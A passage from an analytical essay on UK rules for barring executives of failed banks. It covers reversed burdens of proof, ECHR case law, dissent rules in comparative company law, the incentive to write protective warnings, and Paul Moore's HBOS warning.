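| People covered | Directors | Senior people with relevant responsibilities | The senior manager responsible for that area | The senior manager responsible for that area |
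| What the regulator must prove | The failure and the directorship | The successful case and the relevant responsibility | The breach and the responsibility | The breach, the responsibility and the lack of reasonable steps |
| What the individual must prove | No responsibility for the failure and no contribution to it | All reasonable steps to prevent or mitigate the failing | The steps reasonable for someone in that position | Nothing |
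| Main consequence | Refusal of a new senior post | Any civil sanction, including a ban | Enforcement action | Enforcement action |

The replacement was stronger in some ways. It covered misconduct at banks that survived, and it let regulators act against people who were not looking for a new job. RBS's fine for manipulating LIBOR would have met the Commission's first condition.

But it was no longer a bar triggered by a firm's failure. A bank can ruin itself without breaking a rule, and RBS had met the minimum capital requirement of its day. The FSA brought no case against RBS over its collapse, so the Commission's rule probably would not have applied to that failure either. Turner had wanted to deal with risks that were legal and, in another industry, perhaps acceptable. The 2013 Act did not cover those risks unless they were serious enough for its new criminal offence.

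### The second retreat

The presumption of responsibility was due to take effect on 7 March 2016. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would replace the presumption before then, so no banker had to rebut it. Senior managers would still have to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas, but regulators would have to prove that a manager had failed to do so.

The official reasons against reversing the burden of proof concerned the expansion of the rules from banking to the whole financial industry. The Treasury argued that a reversed burden would be disproportionate for the newly covered firms, most of which were much smaller and simpler than banks. It made the same argument for small building societies and for credit unions, which often rely on volunteer managers. It also wanted one standard for everyone, partly so that firms could not move business to wherever the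 rules were lighter.

According to regulators' estimates in the Treasury's paper, the banking rules covered 935 firms with about 10,000 senior managers, including those at credit unions. Extending the rules would add nearly 60,000 firms and about 92,000 senior managers, 45,000 of them in consumer credit.

None of this explains why the largest banks should benefit from a change meant to protect small firms. According to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords] Debate* (2016), a defender of the bill told the House of Commons that keeping the reversed burden for banks alone would "raise serious questions of fairness and competition". Turner would have answered that banks are different because their failures hurt people who had no say in their decisions. But the same is true of some large insurers and investment firms, so a threshold based on size or on the danger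 to outsiders would have been fairer than one based on sector. Regulators had already designed lighter requirements for banks, building societies and credit unions with assets under £250m.

The government was already considering whether to apply the Commission's reforms to the rest of the industry when it accepted the reversed burden in July 2013, so the expansion wasn't a complete surprise. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, accused ministers of "a complete volte-face within two years" without a plausible justification. Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL]* (2015) reproduces his speech.

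Both regulators played down the loss of the presumption. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over part of the FSA's work, its acting head said the presumption could have been helpful but had never been a panacea. City A.M.'s *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* quoted the Bank of England as saying the new duty made little difference, and also mentioned fears that talented bankers would leave London.

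Supporters of the presumption replied, reasonably, that if reversing the burden of proof made so little difference, or even helped bankers as some critics claimed, the industry should have been lobbying to keep it. One peer told the House of Lords that she had heard of no such request.

### The burden of proof and human rights

The fairness objection was also a legal one. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right to be presumed innocent. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (June 2013) questioned whether the Commission had considered this article, at least where criminal proceedings ran alongside or followed regulatory ones.

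The House of Lords debated the point in December 2015, as transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015). Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, said that the reversed burden applied to a civil matter, so Article 6(2) was irrelevant. Lord Brown, a retired judge, had little doubt that Article 6 would apply, because a finding of misconduct led to punishment and public disgrace. Lord Pannick, a barrister, agreed that courts treat a disciplinary offence as criminal for this purpose if sanctions follow. Another peer noted that the minister who introduced the 2013 Act had certified it as compatible with the Convention. Lord Brown replied that such a certificate was by no means conclusive.

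Since *Engel v Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights has decided whether a measure is criminal by looking at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, as well as the label in domestic law. The presumption of responsibility could have led to an unlimited fine, which looks much more like punishment than a refusal to approve someone for a new post. In *D.C., H.S. and A.D. v United Kingdom* (1999), the Court treated the disqualification of company directors as regulatory rather than criminal because it banned them from running companies without a court's permission and did not involve a fine or prison. The Treasury's abandoned 2012 proposal was therefore probably less open to legal challenge than the measure that replaced it.

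Even where Article 6(2) applies, it does not forbid every reversed burden of proof. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the Court allowed legal presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. British health and safety law has reversed the burden since 1974, so an employer accused of endangering workers has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Lord Brennan asked why bankers should face a lighter burden than employers who could go to prison. Black and Kershaw had also used the health and safety precedent in January 2013, when they urged the Commission to consider reversing the burden in cases about regulatory breaches.

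Lord Brown answered that courts generally accept such burdens only for fairly minor regulatory offences that carry little disgrace. His own example weakens the point, because in 2008 he was one of the judges who upheld the burden on employers in an area of law that deals with deaths and serious injuries at work.

Lord Brown was more persuasive about the difference between two kinds of burden. A person with a legal burden has to prove a fact and loses if the tribunal remains unsure. A person with an evidential burden only has to point to some evidence that raises the possibility, and the accuser must then disprove it. Lord Brown thought the courts would quite likely read the 2013 Act as imposing the lighter burden, in which case it would have "precious little effect". A post-failure bar with only an evidential burden would have the same weakness, because one cautious memo could be enough to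 put the burden of proving the whole case back on the regulator.

Under the civil standard of proof, reversing the legal burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. Lord Pannick argued that missing evidence did not justify a reversal, because a regulator could use the lack of a paper trail to show that a manager had not taken reasonable steps. If he was right, a careless manager would lose under either rule. But his argument is weaker when a failed bank's records are chaotic, because a gap may not show what any individual did or failed to do. The burden of proof then determines who loses, and under Turner's rule that would be the person who had helped to run the bank.

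An executive might also claim a right to practise a profession. The Convention contains no such general right, but it limits how a state can exclude people from work. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v Belgium* (1981), the Court held that doctors suspended from practice were entitled to a fair hearing, even though the proceedings were disciplinary. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v Lithuania* (2004), it ruled against a law that kept former KGB officers out of a wide range of private-sector jobs, partly because the ban was disproportionate.

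These cases support a narrow bar. Refusing someone another senior post at a bank is easier to defend than excluding them from positions of responsibility throughout financial services, which Turner proposed in 2011. The cases also support giving executives a right to see the bank's records, because a hearing is hardly fair if the executive has to prove what happened inside the bank and only the regulator can read its files.

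## What an executive must have done to be exempt

Access to a failed bank's records helps an executive only if they show conduct that supports an exemption. Turner's 2011 wording listed three acts: identifying the causes of failure, arguing against them and seeking to rectify them. Read literally, this wording requires all three for the warning defence.

### The three acts

Identifying a risk does little on its own to justify an exemption, and could even count against the executive. Someone who privately concluded in 2007 that RBS borrowed too much short-term money, and told nobody, seems more to blame than a colleague who missed the danger. Requiring executives to have identified a risk is still useful because it rules out exemptions for general pessimism, such as thinking the economy looked fragile without identifying anything wrong with the bank.

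Arguing against the risk adds much more, because it gives other people a chance to change course. It also takes some courage. HM Treasury noted that the way RBS designed pay had discouraged the chief executive's direct reports from challenging him.

Seeking to rectify the problem is the hardest of the three requirements. Turner asked only for an attempt, which is sensible because the firm might not have failed if the attempt had succeeded. But the attempt has to fit the person's powers. The head of a trading division can sell risky positions on her own authority, whereas a non-executive director can do little more than ask for a review, propose an alternative and vote.

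The phrase "causes of failure" is harder to apply than any of the three verbs. The Financial Services Authority found six main factors behind the collapse of RBS, and HM Treasury blamed the bank's board and senior management for five of them. Suppose a director had opposed the purchase of ABN AMRO but supported the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing. He would lose the exemption if he had to oppose every cause, but would keep it if one objection were enough, whatever else he approved. The Treasury noticed a similar difficulty when it considered whom to prosecute after a failure, because a director might have voted for some of the relevant proposals and against others. It would be fairer to ask what each person did about each major cause on which they had a say.

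The regulator also identifies the causes with hindsight, which the executive didn't have. Suppose a director advised against buying ABN AMRO because it would be hard to integrate, but the worst losses came from its credit securities. The director misjudged how the deal would hurt the bank, but following the advice would have avoided those losses. Such a warning should count if the action it recommended would have made the failure less likely or less costly.

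### Opposing the risk or not contributing to it

A finance director who argues against a takeover, loses the vote and then raises the debt to pay for it would probably fail the Treasury's 2012 test, because she contributed to the failure. Under Turner's test, she has a good claim to exemption if she tried to reduce the danger while carrying out the plan, for example by insisting on long-term debt, but not if she simply borrowed whatever was cheapest.

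Turner's test works better in her case. Companies depend on people who argue against a lawful decision and then help carry it out, and the Treasury's wording would push them to obstruct it or leave. But an executive who objects in May and spends June assuring investors that the deal is safe has abandoned the objection and should not be exempt.

The head of the bank's branches, by contrast, may know nothing about the losses building up in its trading division. Turner's test would still bar him, because he could not have opposed a risk he was unaware of. The Treasury's test would probably exempt him, which seems right if trading was someone else's responsibility and nothing in his board papers should have alarmed him. The chief executive should not have the same excuse, because the job includes finding out about such losses. If ignorance were a general defence, senior executives would have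 a reason not to read the risk reports.

A good rule would therefore exempt executives who could show either that they opposed the risk, or that they took no part in the relevant decisions and had no reason to know of the danger. The second exemption should be narrow, and harder for more senior executives to claim.

### Strong and weak warnings

Warnings differ in how specific and how early they are, who receives them, what remedy they propose and what the executive does when overruled. The table shows invented examples of weak and strong versions of a warning about the ABN AMRO deal.

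| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The takeover carries significant risks | If we pay with short-term debt and the markets close, we will run out of cash |
| Timing | April 2008 | April 2007, before the bid |
| Recipient | A colleague | The whole board |
| Remedy | Proceed with caution | Pay with new shares, or withdraw unless ABN AMRO allows a full inspection |
| After losing the argument | No further action | Raise it again when conditions worsen, then go to the regulator |

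A specific warning is valuable because it can turn out to be wrong. An executive who predicts that the bank will run out of cash in certain conditions has made a definite claim, and has given the board a reason to test whether the bank could survive those conditions. Nobody can disprove the statement that a takeover carries significant risks, so an executive can attach it to every proposal without endangering his or her reputation.

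A warning also has to come while people can still act on it. According to the Financial Services Authority, RBS realised in early April 2008 that it needed more capital, so a director who first raised the subject that month would have been telling the board what it already knew. A late warning can still deserve some credit if it would have limited the damage, or if the executive had only just joined. Very early warnings can also be of little use, because colleagues have good reason to stop listening to an executive who predicts disaster every year for a decade, even though the prediction will eventually come true.

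The warning should reach somebody with the power to stop the risk. For most executives that means the board, or a board committee if their manager ignores them. In 2012 HM Treasury also suggested requiring boards to tell the regulator if they learned of a significant risk that the bank would no longer qualify for its licence. That duty would do little to help a lone dissenter, because the other directors could decide that no such risk existed. A dissenter needs a separate right to approach the regulator in confidence. Confidentiality is especially important at a bank, because news of the warning could start a run on deposits.

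Requiring overruled directors to resign would be a poor rule. Resignation removes an opponent of the risk from the board, and a director who leaves "for personal reasons" warns nobody. In the English disqualification case *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Gash* (1997), the judge did not accept that a director who had opposed his company's policy was unfit merely because he stayed on the board. A director may reasonably stay to try to influence the others, but this excuse is weaker once he has plainly lost all influence and remains only for the fees or the status.

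### Recorded dissent in company law

Company law has long had a simpler form of the warning defence. In the United States it appears in section 8.24(d) of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that state legislatures can adopt as company law. The American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020) reports that 33 jurisdictions have adopted all or nearly all of the Act.

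The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8.24* gives that state's version. A director who attends a board meeting counts as having agreed to whatever the board does there, with three exceptions:

- the director objects, at the start or promptly on arriving, to holding the meeting or doing business at it;
- the minutes record the director's dissent or abstention;
- the director gives written notice of dissent or abstention to the person chairing the meeting before it ends, or to the company immediately afterwards.

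Nobody who voted in favour can use these exceptions. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* has almost identical wording.

Like Turner's rule, the section treats silence as agreement, but it requires much less of the director. A recorded abstention is enough, and the director need not give reasons, propose an alternative or take any further step. This is reasonable for a rule meant to establish who approved a decision, for instance when directors become personally liable for an unlawful dividend. But it would make a ban far too easy to escape.

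Another weakness of the third exception is that a Massachusetts director can stay silent during the meeting, let everyone assume he agrees, and hand in a letter of dissent as soon as it ends. This protects him but gives his colleagues no chance to reconsider. Maryland prevents this by requiring the director to announce his dissent at the meeting and also put it in writing, as Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 2-410* shows. An older text, Justia's *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 2-410*, allowed 24 hours to send the written version by certified mail. A warning defence should follow Maryland's rule, since a warning is meant to reach people while they can still act on it.

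Italian law goes further. Article 2392 of the Civil Code makes directors jointly liable to the company for losses that result from breaches of their duties. The FAO, a UN agency with a database of national laws, holds the text of the 2003 reform. To escape liability, a director must meet all of these conditions:

- be free of fault;
- have the dissent entered in the board's minute book without delay;
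- immediately inform the chair of the statutory auditors in writing.

Chambers' *Technology M and A 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes the exemption in the same terms, so it appears to be unchanged.

The last condition is the most useful for a post-failure bar. Besides checking accounts, statutory auditors in Italy supervise how the company is run, can inspect it at any time and can call a shareholders' meeting if they find serious wrongdoing that needs urgent action. A dissenting director must therefore alert people outside the board who can act on the problem. A bank's regulator could have the same role under Turner's rule.

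The article also makes directors liable if they know of something harmful and fail to do what they can to prevent it or reduce its consequences. This is close to Turner's third act. Ignorance is a weak excuse, because article 2381 requires directors to keep themselves informed and lets each of them ask for information about the company's management. However, directors are not normally liable for breaches in functions that the company has given to someone else.

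Spain's version is article 237 of its companies law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2010). When a board takes a harmful decision, all its members are jointly liable unless they prove they qualify for an exemption. Turner's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the director. To be exempt, a director must have taken no part in adopting or carrying out the decision, and must also show that he or she did not know of it, did everything appropriate to prevent the harm, or at least expressly opposed it.

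The condition about carrying out the decision would probably deny the exemption to the finance director who argued against the takeover and then borrowed the money for it. The article is more lenient in another respect, because it doesn't require a director to do more than openly oppose the decision.

In *Francis v United Jersey Bank* (1981), New Jersey's Supreme Court held the estate of Lillian Pritchard liable after her sons took millions of dollars from the family's reinsurance brokerage. She was a director but knew almost nothing about the business and did not read its accounts. State law presumed that directors who attended a meeting agreed with its decisions unless they put their dissent on record. The court said that recorded dissent would often clear a director who had also tried to persuade the others, but Pritchard had done neither. It expected her to object once she discovered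 the wrongdoing, and to resign if the others would not correct it. Her case concerned plain misappropriation, so it's a better guide to the excuse of ignorance than to disputes about commercial risk.

The next table applies the five tests to four invented executives who sit on the board. The results are based only on the wording of the tests, and a court or regulator might disagree with some of them. For Massachusetts, "yes" means only that the law does not presume the director agreed.

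| Executive | Turner, 2011 | Treasury, 2012 | Massachusetts | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objected on the record, then carried out the plan | Depends on efforts to reduce the risk | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Missed the meeting and knew nothing | No | Possibly | Yes | Only if free of fault | Probably |
| Abstained on the record without giving reasons | No | Possibly | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
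| Objected on the record, proposed an alternative and took no part | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, after telling the statutory auditors | Yes |

### Why protective warnings would multiply

These defences were designed for lawsuits, which most directors never face. A post-failure bar would give every senior bank executive a reason to prepare a defence, including those who are happy with the risks.

Suppose a bar would cost an executive £10m in lost earnings and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. The expected loss is 2% of £10m, or £200,000. A memo that is certain to secure the exemption is therefore worth £200,000 to the executive, and one with a 50% chance of working is worth £100,000. A few hours of drafting and an irritated boss will usually be a far smaller loss, and a cautious executive would pay more than the expected loss to be safe.

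The regulator then has to work out which warnings were sincere. Suppose that 20 of every 100 executives really oppose a risk, and 19 of those 20 write a warning. The value of a warning depends on how many of the other 80 also write one.

| Per 100 executives | 10% of the others warn | 80% of the others warn |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warnings | 19 | 19 |
| Protective warnings | 8 | 64 |
| All warnings | 27 | 83 |
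| Chance that a given warning is sincere | 70% | 23% |

In the first case, a warning is good evidence of opposition. In the second, it's almost no evidence, because the regulator would have put the chance of opposition at 20% before reading the warning. If 95% of the others warned too, the chance would stay at exactly 20%.

A board that received 27 warnings before the rule now receives 83, of which the same 19 are sincere. Directors may reasonably start to skim them. The rule could then make a failure more likely, because directors could miss the objections it was meant to encourage.

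It is uncertain how many executives would behave this way, but people often protect themselves against smaller threats than the loss of a career. In *C. Y. A.* (2019), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers at a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the best option for the organisation and picks one that is safer for the manager. On average, the managers described about a quarter of their ten most important decisions of the past year as defensive. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 specialist doctors in Pennsylvania in May 2003, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

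Neither survey covered bankers, and both relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. They also measured defensive decisions, which are more harmful than defensive memos because they change what the organisation or the patient gets. HM Treasury expected a related effect from its proposed crime of reckless management, which it thought would probably slow decisions down and might lead a responsible board to take legal advice on whether a plan was reckless. Some delay would be welcome at a bank that bids for a rival on the basis of two folders and a CD, but legal advice can also become another document that executives use to protect themselves.

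### Requirements that make a warning worth believing

The obvious remedy is to make the exemption require a larger sacrifice than writing a memo, to separate executives who fear a failure from those who only want protection just in case. Suppose an executive has to give up £500,000, perhaps by declining a bonus tied to the risky business. This is worthwhile only if they think the chance of failure is above 5%, because 5% of a £10m loss is £500,000. An executive who believes the chance is 2% would be giving up £500,000 to avoid an expected loss of £200,000, while one who believes it is 10% would be avoiding an expected loss of £1m.

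The requirement also excludes some sincere people. Suppose 60% of the real opponents meet it, along with 5% of the others. Of 100 executives, 12 sincere and 4 insincere ones would qualify, so 75% of claims would be sincere. But 8 of the 20 real opponents would face the bar if the bank failed, compared with 1 when a memo was enough. Requiring executives to give up a fixed sum would also deter a young one with a mortgage more than a rich one near retirement. This is a reason to demand personal sacrifice only from people with real power over the risk, and not to fix the sum.

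Requiring executives to propose a remedy is less demanding but still serves some of the same purpose. An executive who secretly wants a takeover runs a risk by recommending that the bank withdraw, because the board might agree and the executive would then lose the bonus. The risk is small if everyone knows that the board will refuse. Even then, the regulator can assess whether a concrete proposal would have helped.

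A vote against a proposal is better evidence of opposition than a cautious memo, because directors who want the proposal to pass cannot all vote against it. Every member of an 11-person board can write a cautious memo about a takeover and still approve it, but at most five can vote against it if it is to pass by a majority. A few could still safely vote against it once they knew it had enough support, so a vote against should not be enough for exemption. It should still be required of anyone who had a vote. American law already takes this position by not letting directors who voted in favour record a dissent.

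Most executives below the board have no vote, so the best substitute is a written objection that names the danger, proposes an alternative and reaches the board in time, followed by a further step if the board ignores it. They should lose the defence if they promoted the same plan elsewhere. Turner's 2011 wording can support these conditions because it requires an effort to put things right. The looser test reported by the BBC, under which a director need only have argued against the bad deals, would exempt executives who had only written memos.

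## How a claimed warning is checked

Objections, alternative plans and votes can exempt an executive only if the regulator can establish, often years later, that they happened. Turner's rule never took effect, so nobody had to work out how to do this. The check would look like an ordinary regulatory hearing, except that the executive would have to show that they gave the warning, and many of the witnesses would face the same ban.

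### The steps and what goes wrong

A workable check would probably need eight steps:

1. Secure the records. On the day the bank fails, the authority copies its board papers, e-mails and internal messages. Managers may already have deleted things by then, so the duty to preserve records should begin when the regulator starts to doubt the bank's survival.
2. Give the applicant access. Fairness requires this, but it also lets the applicant build a story around whatever has survived. The authority can limit the problem by taking a signed account before it opens the files.
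3. Date each document. The date typed on a memo proves nothing, and anyone can change a computer's clock. Recipients' copies and the bank's back-ups are better evidence because the author doesn't control them.
4. Match the warning to the cause of the failure. The authority cannot do this until it knows the cause, which may take years to establish.
5. Trace who received the warning and what followed. A memo on page 280 of a board pack has reached every director, though perhaps none of them read it. Replies, agenda items and changes of plan show that somebody did.
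6. Hear witnesses. A director who confirms that she heard the warning also admits that she ignored it, so she has a reason to deny it. Two directors may instead agree to vouch for each other. Junior staff who prepared the papers face no bar and may be more reliable.
7. Decide, with written reasons. Otherwise the applicant cannot tell whether the authority disbelieved the warning or thought it too weak.
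8. Allow an appeal. The tribunal should be able to look at the evidence afresh, but an appeal that lasts three years works like a three-year ban even if the executive wins.

The fourth step could delay all the later ones. HBOS, a bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, failed in October 2008. The official account, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), appeared seven years later. It was written by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over bank supervision from the FSA. Work on it did not begin until late 2012, after two enforcement investigations had ended. In July 2014 the regulators began showing people the passages about them and inviting comments, a process lawyers call Maxwellisation. The report was published 16 months later.

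An executive who applied for a post in 2010 would have had to wait five years for the full inquiry's account of the causes. The authority should probably decide each case on a provisional view of the causes and reopen it if the full inquiry contradicts that view. Some executives would later lose their exemption, but the alternative is to ban everyone while the inquiry runs.

### Which records to trust

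A record can mislead the authority if the executive invented the warning after the failure, or if someone else suppressed a real one. The best evidence is therefore evidence that neither of them controls.

| Source | Inventing a warning later | Suppressing a real warning | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Hard, because the whole board approves them | Easy, because the secretary can leave dissent out | Whether silence meant agreement |
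| Risk reports | Hard once colleagues have copies | Fairly easy, because a manager can soften the report or withhold it | Whether anyone read it |
| E-mails | Hard if recipients' copies survive | Hard if many people received them | What people said in person |
| Regulator's files | Very hard | Hard for the bank, easier for the regulator | Whether the board heard the warning too |
| Copy lodged with an outsider at the time | Very hard | Hard | Whether anyone who could act received it |

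Minutes often omit dissent for ordinary reasons. Company secretaries usually record what a board decided rather than who said what, partly because minutes can end up in court. The board then approves the draft at its next meeting, so the majority decides how the minority's views are recorded. Chairmen also settle many disagreements privately before the meeting, and a director who has lost the argument may vote with the others to show unity. RBS's unanimous minutes are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they look, although the FSA's interviews with former directors also suggested that the board had agreed.

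Mike Ellis, the finance chief of HBOS, defended the bank's practice of not keeping verbatim minutes in an e-mail to a colleague who wanted a minute changed. He wrote that verbatim minutes would take too long and that the bank did not want people "speaking – just for the record". He had a point, because barring executives of failed firms unless they had warned of the risks would encourage that kind of speech. But a board can record in one sentence that a member objected and why.

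Regulators' files are much harder for a bank to tamper with, but a regulator that received a warning and did nothing has a reason to play it down. James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, also sat on the FSA's board. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he had unduly influenced the bank's supervision, but an executive thinking of reporting him could not have known that.

An executive could also leave a sealed copy of the warning with a solicitor. If the contents are too sensitive, the executive could deposit only a hash, a short code that is computed from the document and changes if anyone alters a word. The hash later proves that the document existed on the date of the deposit.

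A letter lodged with a solicitor does not prove that the executive believed the warning in it. A dishonest executive could lodge a letter opposing a takeover with one solicitor and a letter supporting it with another, then later produce whichever was useful. Someone who lodged 40 letters about 40 different risks would probably be right about at least one. The regulator should therefore run a single register and consider everything the applicant put in it, including warnings about risks that never materialised.

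### Paul Moore's account

Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accountants KPMG, headed the HBOS department that oversaw compliance with the FSA's rules. He lost his job at the end of 2004. In February 2009, four months after the bank failed, he sent a memorandum about it to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprinted the text.

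Moore wrote that he had told the board it should slow down. His department had reviewed whether the sales culture had got out of control, and he reported to a board meeting that it had. According to Moore, the minutes left out his advice to consider "exactly what level of sales growth is achievable" without putting customers and staff at risk. He complained to Ellis, who replied with the e-mail about speaking for the record and advised him to take any concerns to the company secretary.

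A second dispute concerned the audit committee. Moore said the full version of a critical report on Halifax, the bank's retail arm, had been missing from the committee's papers, so he sent it out late. Ellis complained that this made it look as if "we're making an issue of it when we're not". According to Moore, the committee's chairman thanked him and said he now understood how serious the problems were.

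Crosby then removed Moore and put Jo Dawson in charge of risk, whom Moore described as primarily a sales manager with no experience of managing risk. Moore claimed unfair dismissal under whistleblowing law. HBOS settled the claim in mid-2005 for what he called substantial damages, and he stayed quiet under a gagging order until he decided to break it.

The bank's former leaders rejected Moore's account. Andy Hornby, who had run the retail business before succeeding Crosby, answered "Absolutely not" when the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2009) asked whether executives had threatened Moore and his team. Lord Stevenson, the former chairman, denied that the minutes had left out Moore's concerns. He relied on KPMG's work, which he called a "very extensive independent study".

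Crosby said that Moore's job had become redundant. Moore told the Sunday Herald that this was impossible because the regulator required every bank to have somebody in the post. His argument isn't conclusive, since HBOS was moving the required function into Dawson's larger job.

### KPMG's review

Moore and his solicitor took his complaint to the FSA on 20 December 2004. The FSA put Dawson's approval on hold and agreed with HBOS that an outside firm should investigate. Its supervisors thought PricewaterhouseCoopers had a possible conflict of interest because it had just reported on the bank's risk management. KPMG also had a possible conflict, as the bank's auditor, but the supervisors preferred its work and thought a separate part of the firm could investigate.

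The supervisors suggested that HBOS get Moore's formal consent to KPMG doing the review, then failed to press the point. Moore later told the official inquiry that he had not objected at the outset. One of the two KPMG partners on the review had previously worked in the same team as Moore. KPMG also had a commercial interest in HBOS. *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (domain-b, 2009) put KPMG's fees from HBOS at £11.4m in the latest year.

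KPMG's investigators spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people, including Moore, Crosby, Hornby and the non-executive directors. In April 2005 they reported no evidence that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing his job too well. They thought his poor relationships with senior colleagues had been a key factor, and they saw nothing to suggest that Dawson was unfit for her post. They told the supervisors that the non-executives had criticised Moore so strongly that the case against him was "largely incontestable".

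Moore complained that KPMG had failed to interview key witnesses, and Crosby that it had interviewed far too many people for far too long. The more serious weakness was which witnesses KPMG believed. The non-executives sat on the board whose judgement Moore had questioned, and their opinion of him could not show whether he was right about the sales culture. The FCA and PRA quote no finding that settles whether retail sales were growing too fast for the bank's controls.

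Both the bank and its regulator nevertheless used the review in 2009 to answer Moore's public criticism. The FSA said in a statement, carried in Global Custodian's *FSA Issues Statement Related To Risk Function At HBOS*, that it and KPMG had "fully investigated" his specific allegations.

### What the later inquiries found

In their 2015 report, the FCA and PRA called the choice of KPMG for the review "inappropriate even by the standards of the time". But they thought the review appeared comprehensive, and that the supervisors could reasonably rely on it because the supervisors had no concerns about the non-executives in 2005. That is a fair judgement of the supervisors, but it gives little support to the review's conclusions, because the regulators also found that the board had failed to challenge a flawed business model.

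The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had been harsher two years earlier. Its *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) called the bank's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" and said its faults were a matter of design. It also criticised the FSA for taking too much comfort from reports by third parties whose interests differed from the FSA's.

Neither finding settles whether Moore's warning would have met Turner's test. The table compares his main claims with the evidence from the time.

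| Moore's claim | Evidence from the time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| He told the board that sales growth might be unsafe | Ellis's e-mail about the minutes | Moore raised a problem with the minutes at the time; his exact words are unconfirmed |
| He sent the audit committee the full critical report | Ellis's e-mail about its circulation | The report went out, and Ellis objected |
| Parts of the bank resisted challenge | The FSA's record of the December 2004 meeting | He told the regulator this about the retail business |
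| Crosby dismissed him for his warnings | KPMG's interviews and the settlement | Unresolved, since companies also settle to avoid publicity |

The e-mails come from Moore's own memorandum, so an authority would need to find the originals on the bank's servers. If they are genuine, Moore did not invent the dispute after the crash. They also suggest Stevenson's flat denial was too confident.

It is harder to check whether the warning was about the risks that caused the failure. According to the FSA's record, Moore complained in 2004 about the retail business and said he had good relations with all the other divisions. But the losses that ruined HBOS came from those other divisions. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated that loans to companies lost about £25bn between 2008 and 2011, that lending in Ireland and Australia lost £14.5bn, and that the treasury division lost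 £7.2bn. It concluded that these losses would have made the bank insolvent.

By 2009 Moore was describing the problem more broadly. The Independent quoted him as blaming a "grow assets at all costs" strategy for the bank's downfall. This later account fits the failure much better than the complaint in the FSA's file does, but an authority should give more weight to the file. Moore would have a good claim to have warned about weak internal challenge, which the Commission later treated as an important cause, but the documents give him a much weaker claim to have warned about the corporate lending.

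He would not have needed the exemption, because he left almost four years before the failure, outside any look-back period of a year or two. The same files contain a less famous warning from Angela Smith, who oversaw financial and operational risk. She told FSA supervisors in March 2005 that senior management "placed little weight" on improving risk management within the business lines. She was satisfied with the controls across HBOS except in its international businesses.

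That exception looks impressive given the later losses in Ireland and Australia, but it would also count against her, because she had accepted the controls in the division that lost the most. An authority that asked only whether she had warned the regulator would miss that acceptance.

No tribunal tested this evidence in a case against Crosby, Hornby or Stevenson. The FSA took action against one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending. A barrister, Andrew Green, later called the FSA's decision not to investigate ten other former managers "materially flawed", according to The Independent's *Bank and FCA end probe into HBOS bankers with no action*. The regulators opened new investigations in 2016 and closed them in 2022 without action. The Bank of England said statutory time limits had restricted the investigations.

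### Judging an old warning after the failure

Anyone who checks a warning after a firm collapses already knows the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, listed four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The bias remained in another experiment, in which he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

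Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of blame in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay somebody to watch a drawbridge that might trap debris and cause a flood. The precaution seemed necessary to 24% of those who had to decide in advance, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not taking it. Some of the second group also heard a judge's instruction to guard against hindsight, but it made no significant difference.

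The results suggest that the legal rule against using hindsight, which the FSA had to follow in the RBS case, is hard to obey. But the participants were not regulators with months to read a bank's files, and neither experiment asked anyone to assess an old warning.

Hindsight could bias the check for or against the applicant. A memo that mentioned "funding pressures" in 2006 looks prophetic after the bank has run out of cash, although its author may have meant only a slightly higher interest bill. But hindsight also makes the danger look more obvious than it was, so the authority may ask why the applicant did not go further, or may refuse to believe that someone in another division had no reason to know. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

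van Deventer shows how quickly a verdict can form. In March 2009 he wrote that HBOS had been warned, had ignored the warning and had "shot the messenger", on the strength of Moore's memorandum. KPMG had considered the dispute in 2005 without knowing that the bank would fail, but that did not make its judgement neutral. HBOS then had a reputation as a success, which made its directors' confidence in themselves look better founded than it was.

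Telling the authority to ignore the outcome will probably not work, so it would be better to hide the outcome from some of the people judging the warning. Suppose the regulator takes ten risk memos from 2006, five from the failed bank and five from similar banks that survived, and removes the names. A panel then rates how specific and urgent each memo is. If the panel can't distinguish the applicant's warning from every bank's routine cautions, the warning was probably routine too.

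The test would not suit every case, because experienced panellists might recognise a large bank from the details and the regulator would need other banks' confidential papers. It also cannot establish whether the board received the memo. It would be most useful where everyone accepts that the document is genuine but they disagree about what it meant.

### Recording the objection before the decision

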